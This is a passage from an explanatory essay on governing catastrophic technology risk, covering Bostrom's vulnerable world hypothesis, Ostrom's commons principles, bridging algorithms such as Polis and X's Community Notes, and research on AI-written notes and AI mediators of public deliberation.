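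The formula also treats everyone as equally dangerous. Suppose instead that 990 of the actors each have an annual risk of 0.05% and the other ten each have a risk of 5%. The average risk is still about 0.1%, and the total risk is still about 63%. But if the 990 safer actors accept restraint and the ten refuse, the remaining risk is about 40%, compared with about 1% if all the actors were equally dangerous. Voluntary agreements are likely to have this weakness, because the people most willing to sign are often those who least need restraining.

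### Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom (2019) argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that no present society could survive such a technology. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use one, but there is a small chance that any randomly chosen person would, out of hatred, for extortion, because of delusions or just to see what happened. In a large enough population, somebody almost certainly would. After the first attack everyone would know that it was possible, which is one reason not to treat people's decisions to attack as independent.

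Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

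- **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes what they do.
- **Limited capacity for global governance.** No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially when countries see vital security interests at stake.
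- **Diverse motivations.** Many actors pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

By this definition, a country can agree almost unanimously that something is intolerable and still be unable to prevent it. Better deliberation would not help much with this part of the problem, because the few dangerous people are not open to persuasion.

Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities that do not depend on such people. In one, powerful states have an incentive to strike first, for instance because whichever side waits will lose its weapons. This can be either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance problem. In another, many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as they might if the climate were far more sensitive to emissions than it is. This is a very large prisoner's dilemma. Communication, incentives and inspection are all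 more useful against these vulnerabilities than against a lone attacker.

He adds the case of a technology with a hidden flaw. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. Nine years later, others underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb by more than half because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. If the earlier calculation had contained such an error, even perfectly coordinated governments might have gone ahead with the test, and only better detection of the flaw would have saved them.

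Bostrom thinks it unreasonable to be confident that his hypothesis is false, though he does not claim to have shown that it is true. He argues that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far stronger policing and global governance. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is growing more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Tang objects to central oversight on more practical grounds. She told the AI Now Institute that no single ministry can monitor everything when intelligence is spread across millions of AI agents, and that a system with one point of control is brittle. But she also said that organised fraud would not stop just because every government signed a treaty against it, which is close to Bostrom's point about the limits of agreement.

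### When groups govern themselves, and where the conditions fail

Ostrom spent much of her career arguing against Garrett Hardin's 1968 claim that the users of a shared resource, such as an open pasture, would inevitably ruin it unless the state took control or divided it into private property. She and her colleagues cite the grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Russia had imposed state-owned collectives, and China had tried collectives and later private plots, while Mongolia had let herders keep moving between seasonal pastures under group ownership. About three-quarters of the Russian pasture had degraded, compared with more than a third of the Chinese and a tenth of the Mongolian.

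Such successes are not universal, and Dietz and colleagues list five conditions that make them more likely. Frontier developers meet some of these conditions, while the users of widely available AI models meet almost none:

| Condition for self-government | Companies training frontier models | Users of models that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Others can monitor behaviour cheaply | Partly: the chip clusters are few, but their use is harder to check | No: a private computer can run a model out of sight |
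| Conditions change at a moderate pace | No | No |
| Members talk face to face and have dense social ties | Partly: there are few companies, but they are rivals | No |
| The group can exclude outsiders cheaply | Partly: frontier compute is expensive | No, once people have copies |
| Members support monitoring and enforcement | Uncertain | Many may, but not the most dangerous |

Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, asks how far the principles that Ostrom drew from long-lasting local institutions apply to global resources and to the risks of new technology. He concludes that most do, with some changes. People affected by the rules should still take part in making them, and monitors should still answer to the public. But the principle of clear boundaries around the resource and its users does not apply. People's interests are also less aligned than they are in a village.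 Stern observes that the users of a local resource bear most of the damage they cause, whereas the harm from global problems falls largely on other places and generations.

Another of Ostrom's principles is that penalties should start low and rise with repeated offences. This could work for frontier developers if the penalties applied to early warning signs, such as a missed safety test, rather than to the catastrophe itself. The fines would have to rise quickly enough to matter to a company that expects to gain a great deal from being first.

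Coordination becomes harder still when it extends from a village to the world. International rules generally rest on treaties that each government can refuse to join, so a government can hold out for special privileges. Cultural differences can make it harder to find shared interests, and faster change makes past lessons less useful. Ostrom and colleagues also point out that people who ruined a local resource could once move elsewhere, which is impossible when the resource is global.

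This last difference undermines one of the main arguments for having many independent centres of authority, which is that communities experimenting separately are unlikely to all fail together. If ten communities each have an independent 10% chance of failure, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one fails is about 65%. Diversity protects the region as a whole as long as failures stay local. If one failure can spread everywhere, the relevant risk is the 65%, and each additional experiment increases it.

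Governments have nevertheless solved some global problems without a world ruler. In 1987, they signed the Montreal Protocol to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Concentrations of those chemicals had been rising faster than those of carbon dioxide, but the rise slowed by the early 1990s, and concentrations later appeared to level off. Dietz and colleagues rightly treat this as evidence that international cooperation can work. But damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount released, so the treaty could succeed even if a few cheated, whereas a ban on releasing an engineered pandemic virus would have to hold for everyone who could make one.

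## Finding statements that opposed groups both accept

A society has to know which responses to a danger its opposed groups would accept before it can agree on one. Several of Plurality's best-known tools look for these responses by bridging, which means ranking statements or content by how much approval they get from groups that usually disagree.

Bridging gives more credit to support that comes from several groups. Majority rule counts all supporters alike, so a large group can win without persuading anybody outside it. Engagement ranking, the usual method on social media, favours the posts most likely to hold people's attention, so a post that enrages its readers can rank very high. A bridging system only sorts statements that people have already written, whereas the parties to a compromise bargain and each give something up. The top-ranked statement may be a compromise, but it may also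 be a fact or a goal that both sides shared without knowing it.

### How Polis works

Polis, launched in 2014, is open-source software for consulting large groups. Taiwan has used it for public debates on subjects such as ride-hailing.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its main street to cars. The organisers post the question with a few opening statements, and participants vote agree, disagree or pass on one short statement at a time. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to other people's. Someone who dislikes a statement has to vote against it or write a better one, which leaves little room for quarrels but also no way to ask people for their reasons. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* that such systems typically lack the depth of face-to-face deliberation, though they cost less to extend to large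 numbers of people.

Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement might count as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. With 100 statements, each person's votes mark a point in a space of 100 dimensions, too many to picture. Principal components analysis finds the few directions along which the votes differ most, and Polis uses two of them as the axes of a map. People who vote alike appear close together, and a clustering algorithm divides them into groups. The algorithm has no data on anyone's party, age or income, so the groups may cut across familiar divisions.

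Polis shows participants which statements are typical of each group and which ones win support in every group. It measures support across groups with a score called group-informed consensus. For each group, the software calculates

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results for all the groups together. Passes count as votes. The extra 1 and 2 prevent a statement from earning a perfect score on one or two votes. A group that has not voted yet counts as 1/2, and the fraction moves towards the group's real level of support as its votes come in.

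Suppose the town's votes produce a group of 90, mostly residents, and a group of 10, mostly shopkeepers. Everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agree, group of 90 | Agree, group of 10 | Agree in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Close the street to cars for good | 85 | 1 | 86 | 86/92 × 2/12 ≈ 0.16 |
| B: Close the street on Sundays | 60 | 7 | 67 | 61/92 × 8/12 ≈ 0.44 |

A majority vote would rank A first, but Polis ranks B well ahead. Because the score is a product, strong opposition in one group lowers it however much the other group likes the idea.

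Each member of the small group has much more influence on the score. One more agreement from a shopkeeper would raise B's score by about 0.055, compared with about 0.007 for a resident. This protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also makes a small group an attractive target for anyone with fake accounts. Scores from different conversations are also not comparable, because they depend on the number of groups. A statement with 80% support in each of two large groups scores about 0.64, but with the same support in each of five it scores about 0.33.

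*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), which Tang co-wrote, says that the Polis score captures a crucial goal but is "largely ad hoc". The organisers could instead rank each statement by its support in the group that favours it least. That would also put B first here, but in other cases the two methods would give different rankings.

Much of the work remains manual. Goldberg and colleagues, including Tang, say that a thorough analysis of one conversation typically takes dozens of hours and some statistical skill. In a large conversation, each person votes on only some of the statements, so moderators may remove near-duplicates to avoid spreading votes too thinly. They also remove abuse, and need training to avoid censoring legitimate opinions.

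### How X decides which notes to show

The *Augmented Deliberation* chapter of *Plurality* describes Community Notes, on the social network X, as the largest attempt at bridging. Contributors write short notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

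The system began as Birdwatch in January 2021, when X was still Twitter. At first it displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) recounts that contributors tended to favour notes by people on their own side, and that the company switched to a bridging algorithm.

Raters can call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0. Each person rates only a small fraction of the notes, so most of the matrix of people and notes is empty. *Community Notes by X* explains how the algorithm models the ratings it does have, as a sum of four terms:

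predicted rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general mean is a baseline for all ratings, and the rater term adjusts for people who are unusually generous or harsh. The product of the two viewpoints is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note term is the approval that remains after accounting for the other terms. The algorithm estimates all these values together to match the actual ratings as closely as possible. The viewpoints have no preset meaning, but in practice they correspond closely to the political left and right.

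In this invented example, the general mean is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, 80 of them have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1:

| | Note term | Note's viewpoint | Predicted rating from the 80 | Predicted rating from the 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Bridging note | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The one-sided note has the higher average, but only because most of the raters share its viewpoint. X shows a note when the note's own term is high enough. For several years, X's public documentation has put the basic threshold at 0.40, which only the bridging note would reach. X also applies other checks and often adjusts its rules, so this threshold does not always determine whether a note is shown.

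*Plurality* describes the note term as a measure of "objective quality". The quotation marks are in the original, and they are needed because the term measures approval that political viewpoint cannot explain. A mistaken note that appeals equally to left and right would also get a high score.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who belong to the team that runs Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note needs about ten ratings in practice. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) explain why notes with few ratings score badly. The algorithm pulls every note's term towards zero with the same strength however many ratings arrive, so a good note needs enough ratings to overcome this pull.

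New contributors earn the right to write notes by rating other people's. They gain standing when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lose it when their ratings differ from it. This discourages careless rating, but it also gives people a reason to guess how others will rate.

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) describes Meta's version, in which the number of raters a note needs depends on who the raters are and how often they disagree. Contributors could not attach notes to advertisements, so the system would not have covered the kind of fraudulent advertisement that Taiwan's citizens' assembly discussed in 2024.

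### Effects on sharing and belief

In 2022 Twitter reported that people who saw a post with a note were on average 15–35% less likely to like or retweet it than people who saw the post alone. More recent research has tried to estimate how a post would have spread without its note. Miller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Slaughter and colleagues that found reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

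The effect of notes on a post's total spread is less certain. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one estimate that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, but also a later analysis by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Delay may explain much of the difference. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research by Renault and colleagues in which notes took 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. If a note then cuts the remaining spread by 46%, the total falls by only about 9%.

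The evidence on belief is more encouraging. The same paper reviews 2024 experiments by Drolsbach and colleagues in which people who saw notes identified misleading posts more accurately. People across the US political spectrum also trusted notes more than warnings that gave no explanation.

But a note that appeals to both sides may not calm an argument. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which displaying notes increased anger in replies by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0%, with larger effects on political posts. Some of that anger may be aimed at whoever posted the falsehood, but the finding is still a reason to measure cooperation directly instead of inferring it from the ratings.

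### Notes that never appear

Most notes never reach the public. Mohammadi and colleagues examined the 1.6 million notes that contributors wrote between January 2021 and January 2025. Only 8.3% reached helpful status, and 87.7% stayed at "Needs More Ratings". Of the posts with a proposed note, 13.55% received a helpful one. Helpful notes took an average of 26 hours to appear.

Miller and colleagues found that in June 2026, 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. That is too few to tell whether the two sides would have agreed, so the lack of a verdict does not always mean that people disagreed. The other 46% had enough ratings for a possible decision, and some of them probably do reflect disagreement.

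X has tried to respond to criticism of the delays. In November 2025, it announced a pilot of a new way of combining ratings. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, links the new method to that criticism.

### Manipulation

Bridging makes it harder to promote a misleading note, because a manipulator has to win over people on both sides. But turning one side against a good note may be enough to suppress it, and partisanship already makes that easier. Earlier research cited in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that contributors were more likely to rate notes as unhelpful if their political opponents had written them.

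Columbia Journalism Review reports an organised attempt to exploit this. The Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had reached helpful status within about three hours but lost it after about a day. Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, but other raters could have changed the result.

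Simulations indicate that even a small attack could stop helpful notes from being published. In a 2025 study that Mohammadi and colleagues review, Truong and colleagues ran the algorithm on more than 15,000 artificial datasets and found that a small fraction of biased or careless raters could be enough.

Some contributors may have commercial motives. Mohammadi and colleagues identify the most prolific contributor in the four-year dataset, who wrote 33,186 notes, as an account that repeatedly warned about cryptocurrency scams and linked only to one antivirus company's website. They think the account was probably automated. The warnings may have been useful, but they also brought the company a lot of publicity.

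### AI-written notes

Since September 2025, X has allowed outside developers to connect AI systems that propose notes. Human contributors still rate the notes. By September 2026, the number of helpful notes per day had risen by 86%, according to Miller and colleagues.

Li and Bakker tested their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. X released a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so the human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. This helps explain why only 13% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of the human notes.

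The AI notes received higher individual ratings than the human notes, by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among raters in the political centre. Li and Bakker then recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a given post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, but the shares that would have reached helpful status did not differ significantly. According to raters' tags, the AI notes used more neutral language and cited better sources.

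The AI's advantage shrank towards both political extremes, but faster on the right. X counts people with viewpoint scores above 0.15 as right-leaning and those below −0.15 as left-leaning. Li and Bakker's coefficients imply that the advantage disappears at about 0.55 on the right but lasts until about −1 on the left. A style that most people find neutral can therefore still appeal less to one side than the other.

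X's own Community Writer, which uses versions of Grok, produced 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that reached helpful status. It did so with only 22% of the ratings. Only AI systems had proposed notes on 42% of the posts with a helpful note, and only people had on 30%. The Community Writer's first surviving draft came before every other writer's on 60% of posts, though an early draft still has to wait for ratings.

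Miller and colleagues emphasise that users decide which notes appear, and that the Community Writer has to follow the same rules as outside AI writers. The company has also published the code and the ratings, so researchers can check its claims. But the company that controls the platform now also writes most of the helpful notes, and raters can only judge notes that have been written.

The rules also affect which notes AI systems attempt. X lets an AI writer publish up to 50 notes a day if its net success rate is 10%, and up to 500 if the rate is 20%. The Community Writer prioritizes posts where it predicts a note will succeed, and deletes notes that are doing badly. This saves raters time, but may also direct effort away from disputes where the two sides are least likely to agree.

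### A social platform built around bridging

Weyl and colleagues would apply bridging to the whole news feed. They argue that people see posts without knowing who else has seen or accepted them, so a post popular in a narrow circle can look like general opinion.

Their remedy depends on common knowledge, meaning that people know something, know that others know it too, and so on. For example, strangers who all speak English may struggle to communicate in their own languages until each discovers that the others speak it. In Weyl and colleagues' model, common belief in a divided community is lower than the average of its members' beliefs, because the least convinced members limit it.

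The platform would label each post with the name of at least one of the reader's communities and how that community had received the post. It would label a bridging post "Americans agree on" and a divisive post "Americans are debating." A Republican might see that Republicans broadly accept a post but the country as a whole does not. Readers could follow the label on a divisive post to the leading arguments on each side. The platform would also look for negative reactions, since it cannot identify divisive posts from approval alone.

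The feed would show bridging posts prominently. It would also give each side of a dispute a fair share of attention, which Weyl and colleagues call balancing. They took both ideas from the Hutchins Commission, whose 1947 report set out principles for the American press. The commission wanted news to present facts and values that people could share, and opinion pages to represent the country's different groups.

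To pay for this, communities and individuals would buy subscriptions that gave more weight to content they valued. Advertisers could reach them only with their consent. People whose posts served a community well would get money or more influence over the feed, and the platform would subsidise poor or emerging communities.

The proposal would replace X's single spectrum with many overlapping communities, which fits Simmel's account of identity much better. It is only a design, though, and its business model assumes that communities will pay for a more coherent feed. If they do, rich communities can buy more influence, and the subsidies will protect the others only if the platform allocates them fairly. The platform would also need to record or infer people's religion, politics and other ties. Such records would be useful to a government like Russia's, which already uses facial recognition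 against protesters.

### Hard cases

Suppose one statement in the town's debate is "The air on the main street breaks the legal pollution limit". Instruments confirm it, and 85 of the 90 residents agree, but only one of the ten shopkeepers does. It scores 0.16, the same as the proposal to ban cars for good, because the score depends only on votes and not on the instrument readings. Likewise, if scientists in a bridging system had rejected the Canadian fishers' doubts about the official cod estimates, those doubts would have ranked below any claim that both groups accepted.

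Community Notes has this problem with politics. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that users never saw 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. They also cite research suggesting that accurate notes are less likely to reach helpful status on more polarising subjects. The post with the most notes in their data is Donald Trump's August 2023 mugshot, which he captioned "Election Interference, Never Surrender!" It received 90 notes, and none reached helpful status. It is harder to judge whether the lack of a visible note was a failure in that case, because the caption is partly political opinion and contributors also use notes to argue that a post needs no correction.

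The notes that do appear seem reliable. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. It may be reasonable to leave a post without a note rather than risk a wrong one, but failing to warn about a new pathogen could do far more harm than a false alarm. A society would therefore need another source of warnings, such as an inspector or a scientific body that can publish findings before the opposed groups accept them. Even Community Notes relies partly on professionals, since one note in twenty explicitly cites fact-checkers, and the share is higher on sensitive subjects.

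Bland statements have the opposite problem. If everyone in the town agrees that "The main street should be a pleasant place", the statement scores about 0.91, more than twice as much as Sunday closing, but it does not help the council decide anything. Organisers can ask for specific proposals, and readers can skip the platitudes, but both require human judgement. Community Notes has less of this problem because a note has to be helpful about a particular post.

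Bridging can also fail if the algorithm draws the groups in the wrong place. Suppose the conversation covers several subjects, and most of the statements concern school spending. The main division in the votes might then separate parents from everyone else, giving two groups of 50 with the shopkeepers spread evenly between them. Nobody has changed their vote on the street, but the scores are now very different:

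| Statement | Score with groups of 90 and 10 | Agree in each group of 50 | Score with two groups of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Close the street to cars for good | 0.16 | 43 and 43 | 44/52 × 44/52 ≈ 0.72 |
| B: Close the street on Sundays | 0.44 | 34 and 33 | 35/52 × 34/52 ≈ 0.44 |

A is ahead again, and the shopkeepers have lost their protection. This could happen by accident, or participants could cause it by flooding the conversation with statements on another subject. Organisers could also cause it through their choice of opening statements.

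Using a single spectrum for a whole platform creates a similar risk. *Plurality* points out that Community Notes places all opinions on one line. If two religious communities in conflict both have members across the political spectrum, a note could win support from left and right while one of the communities overwhelmingly rejects it. Weyl and colleagues warn against accepting any algorithm's division of people into communities without question, since there are thousands of possible divisions. If organisers publish the votes, outsiders can test a result by regrouping voters in several plausible ways. In the town, Sunday closing scores 0.44 under both groupings, while the permanent ban's score depends almost entirely on how voters are grouped.

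## AI as mediator and summariser of public deliberation

Bridging software can collect votes from thousands of people, but it doesn't let them question one another. Citizens' assemblies allow questions but hold only a few hundred people. In a larger group, even reading everyone's contributions is hard. If 5,000 people each write a 65-word paragraph, someone reading 250 words a minute needs nearly 22 hours to read them all.

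Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, relate this to a trilemma described by the political scientist James Fishkin. A public process should include many people, treat them equally and let them think the issue through, but doing all three is hard. A referendum includes everyone and counts their votes equally, but nobody has to discuss anything. An online forum lets many people talk, but organised groups can dominate it. Structured discussions among a random sample are fairer and more thoughtful, but hard to enlarge. They can also be slow. Patients, doctors and others helped to rewrite the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, and the result was widely praised, but it took 20 years.

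Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could ease the trade-off in four roles:

- A summariser condenses what people have said into a report.
- A drafter writes a statement that the group might endorse.
- A facilitator joins a live discussion to ask questions or recap.
- A stand-in speaks for people who are absent.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known drafter is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups, usually of five, with questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

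1. Each person privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and, usually, reasons for it.
2. A language model reads the paragraphs and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
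5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements using the critiques. The participants rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer either of two nearly identical compromises to a one-sided statement, but split their first choices evenly between the compromises. The one-sided statement would win an ordinary vote with 40 votes to 30 for each compromise. In a pairwise comparison, either compromise beats it by 60 to 40. Because people rank the statements instead of scoring them, they also have less to gain from exaggerating how strongly they feel.

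### What the original experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 British adults. Most came from an online recruitment platform, and only a separate group of 200 was chosen to represent the population.

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest advantage over amateurs who had to write without the back-and-forth that a professional mediator would normally use. Outside readers found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

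The critiques improved the statements. In the three main experiments, people preferred the revised version 64–68% of the time. In a further experiment, revisions that used the critiques did better than ones that ignored them, which showed that people did not prefer the revised version just because it came later.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 and an evenly split group scores 0. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to four people in every hundred joining the larger side. It did not rise among people who only read and rated one another's opinions. But in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement had won, so having a good common statement may matter more than whether a person or an AI wrote it.

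Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average. The first statements gave their opinions the same weight, and the revised ones gave them 36%. Even so, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The assembly's 200 representative participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks. On five of nine questions, opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups. Support for trying to reduce the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. Participants heard no experts, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a popular statement can still be wrong.

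### Later trials of live facilitation

The 2026 trials extend the original experiments by testing AI in live conversation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide real donations among charities after five-minute text chats. In the larger of two studies, 675 people each tried one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion and one with an AI that looked for problems such as hasty agreement.

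Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus. There was little room for improvement, since the median consensus score after the first round was already 91 out of 100. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But the imbalance in message counts between talkative and quiet members stayed about the same, and people wrote slightly fewer messages overall.

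The facilitators also changed where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one facilitator and 3.8 points less with the other. Transcripts suggest that the AI repeated unusual proposals in its recaps, which may have made them seem more reasonable. Parisi and colleagues at DeepMind warn that satisfied users are poor evidence of a good process. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which favours the technology, also recommends judging it by the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction.

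Facilitation may be more useful when each member knows something that the others need. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 414 people worked in groups to identify the best of several candidates from information scattered among the members. Groups brought out more information about the best candidate when an AI facilitated the whole group than when members had individual AI help or none. But only half of the facilitated groups had two or more members who ended up with access to all of that candidate's exceptional qualities.

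*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Those who try it may like it, but if sceptics decline to join, the assembly will not represent the population.

### A set of statements instead of one

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can endorse. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead produces a set of statements that represents different views in proportion to their support, following a rule the paper calls balanced justified representation.

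Suppose a town asks 100 people about closing its main street to cars and wants five statements for the council. Sixty people favour closing it, 20 want it left open, and 20 would close it to everyone except disabled drivers. The members of each group of 20 agree only with their own statement:

| Statement | People who agree | Among the five most popular? | In a proportional set? |
|---|---|---|---|
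| Close the street and plant trees | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Close the street and give cafés the space | 58 | Yes | Yes |
| Close the street but let buses through | 55 | Yes | Yes |
| Close the street and add cycle parking | 50 | Yes | No |
| Close the street, starting with weekends | 45 | Yes | No |
| Leave the street open | 20 | No | Yes |
| Close the street except to disabled drivers | 20 | No | Yes |

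A summary of the five most popular statements would leave out 40 people. The proportional rule instead matches every participant with a statement, 20 people to each, so each group of 20 has a claim to one. More precisely, if at least 20 people would all rate some possible statement at, say, 8 out of 10 or higher, the rule must match at least one of them with a statement that person rates that highly.

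The method builds the set one statement at a time. It prompts a language model for the statement that would most please 20 people, judged by the least pleased of them. It then matches those people with the statement, sets them aside and repeats the process with the rest. This satisfies the rule because, when the method first picks anyone from a like-minded group of 20, the whole group is still available. The method could have chosen the statement that everyone in the group rates at 8 or more, so the 20 people it did pick must all rate their statement at 8 or more too.

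The guarantee does not cover a group of nineteen like-minded people, and ten shopkeepers would need a set of ten statements to be covered. For a group of exactly 20, it requires satisfying only one member. The proof also assumes that the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), derives guarantees that depend explicitly on the model's accuracy.

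Fish and colleagues turned 100 Americans' opinions on abortion into five statements, then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of them. Eighty-four said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is good evidence that the method can describe a divided public, though a council using it would still have to choose between the statements.

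### Bowling Green's consultation

Bowling Green, Kentucky, provides a large public test of AI as a summariser. The surrounding Warren County expects to grow from about 150,000 people to 233,000 by 2050. In February and March 2025, it asked residents what they wanted the area to become, and they submitted ideas and voted on them through Polis. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then analysed the results with its Sensemaker tool.

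According to Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI*, 7,890 residents took part, and the final report covered 3,940 ideas in 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Residents cast just over a million votes, or about 130 each, so the average participant voted on about 3% of the ideas. The participants were volunteers and made up about 5% of the county.

By early March, moderators had reduced about 5,500 submissions to nearly 3,500, mainly by removing duplicates (Horowitz 2025, *BG 2050*). Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini, later grouped the ideas by theme, measured agreement on them and wrote a report. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas* reports that Sensemaker did in minutes what would have taken a team days or weeks by hand.

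Doug Gorman, the county's chief executive, told the Bowling Green Daily News that over 80% of feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive (*What Could BG Be?*). Eight volunteer groups reviewed the public's ideas alongside their own. The consultancy InnoEngine and a steering committee combined the groups' recommendations into nine priorities. These appear in the BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan*, which was presented to the county's governing body in April 2026.

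Developing the riverfront, a popular idea, is part of one of the plan's priorities. The first priority is to tell the area's story with "oneness", and others include universal childcare and new career paths. Because the volunteers mixed the public's ideas with their own, it is hard to know which priorities the plan would have included without the consultation. WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project* reports that the exercise inspired a national project, *We the People*, run by Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute.

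### Bias in the summary

A summary can misrepresent people even if every sentence in it is true. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compares summaries by 18 language models. In two case studies, each with 1,000 opinions, the summaries were worse at representing people who thought most Americans disagreed with them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for a question on tariffs and about 0.02 for one on how AI changes people's lives. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared randomly chosen groups instead.

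The gaps are small, and they were measured by an automated judge that agreed only moderately with human raters. The study also compares the models with each other, not with human summarisers, who may have similar faults. But the average gap can be small even when a summary leaves out one person's point entirely, and officials who read only the summary won't know that it is missing.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that AI summaries could neglect speakers because of when they spoke in a debate. Summarising the debate in stages reduced this bias compared with summarising it all at once. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, proposes showing participants how the AI categorised their contributions and letting them report mistakes. He would also bar tools from public use if they protect uncommon views less well than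 human summarisers do.

### Persuasion by the mediator

A mediator that reads everyone's views and drafts the group's conclusion can influence that conclusion. Tessler and colleagues checked whether opinion in their online assembly moved in the direction the AI's statements favoured, and found no significant relationship. The estimate was positive but imprecise, so it does not rule out some influence. The charity experiment shows that a facilitator can affect a decision without being told to take a side.

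Instructions to the AI can matter too. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found a pro-life bias in the context that X's model Grok generated for posts about abortion. The bias was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed one of Grok's guidelines. A bias is easier to fix when its cause is known, but outsiders can only look for the cause if they can test the system.

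Human facilitators have biases too, but if a thousand tables each have a different facilitator, some of those biases will cancel out. A single model used at every table may push all the discussions in the same direction. Organisers could use different models at different tables, leave some tables without AI, and compare the results.

### Simulated citizens

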